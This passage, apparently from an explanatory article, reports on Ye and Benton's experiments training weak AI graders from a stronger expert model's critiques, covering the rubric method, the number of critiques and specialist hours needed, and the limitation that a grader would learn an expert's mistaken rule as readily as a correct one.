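A method that needed fewer expert samples put the expert's advice into the grader's instructions as a rubric. For the stories, it recovered up to 35% of the gain with about 3,000 expert samples, 50 times fewer than direct training. For the plans, it did no better than the weak grader on its own. Most of the expert samples in these experiments were used to check whether the grader was still reliable and to choose between versions of the rubric, which left few for teaching the grader.

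Even with ten times fewer critiques, a small field would still have a lot of work to do. For the research plans, the lighter of the two successful versions began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 each time the training paused. At an hour per critique, each of the twelve specialists would spend 250 hours on the first batch and another 125 at every pause. For the stories, the version that recovered the full gain began with 20,000 critiques, which would take each specialist most of a working year. Smaller batches may not work, because training on only a few critiques at first made the story grader agree less with the expert. Ye and Benton also tried choosing the most informative outputs for the expert to review, such as those the grader scored inconsistently, but this did no better than choosing at random. They tested only two tasks and ran each method once or twice, so the exact savings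 are uncertain.

Using a stronger model as the expert made the experiments possible, since no team of people could have graded 100,000 samples. But the study also assumes that the expert is right, because the same model wrote the critiques and measured the improvement. The experiments are good evidence that a grader can learn one expert's standards from relatively few critiques. If that expert believed the outdated rule, though, the grader would learn it just as efficiently, and the expert's scores would show the model improving as it adopted the rule.
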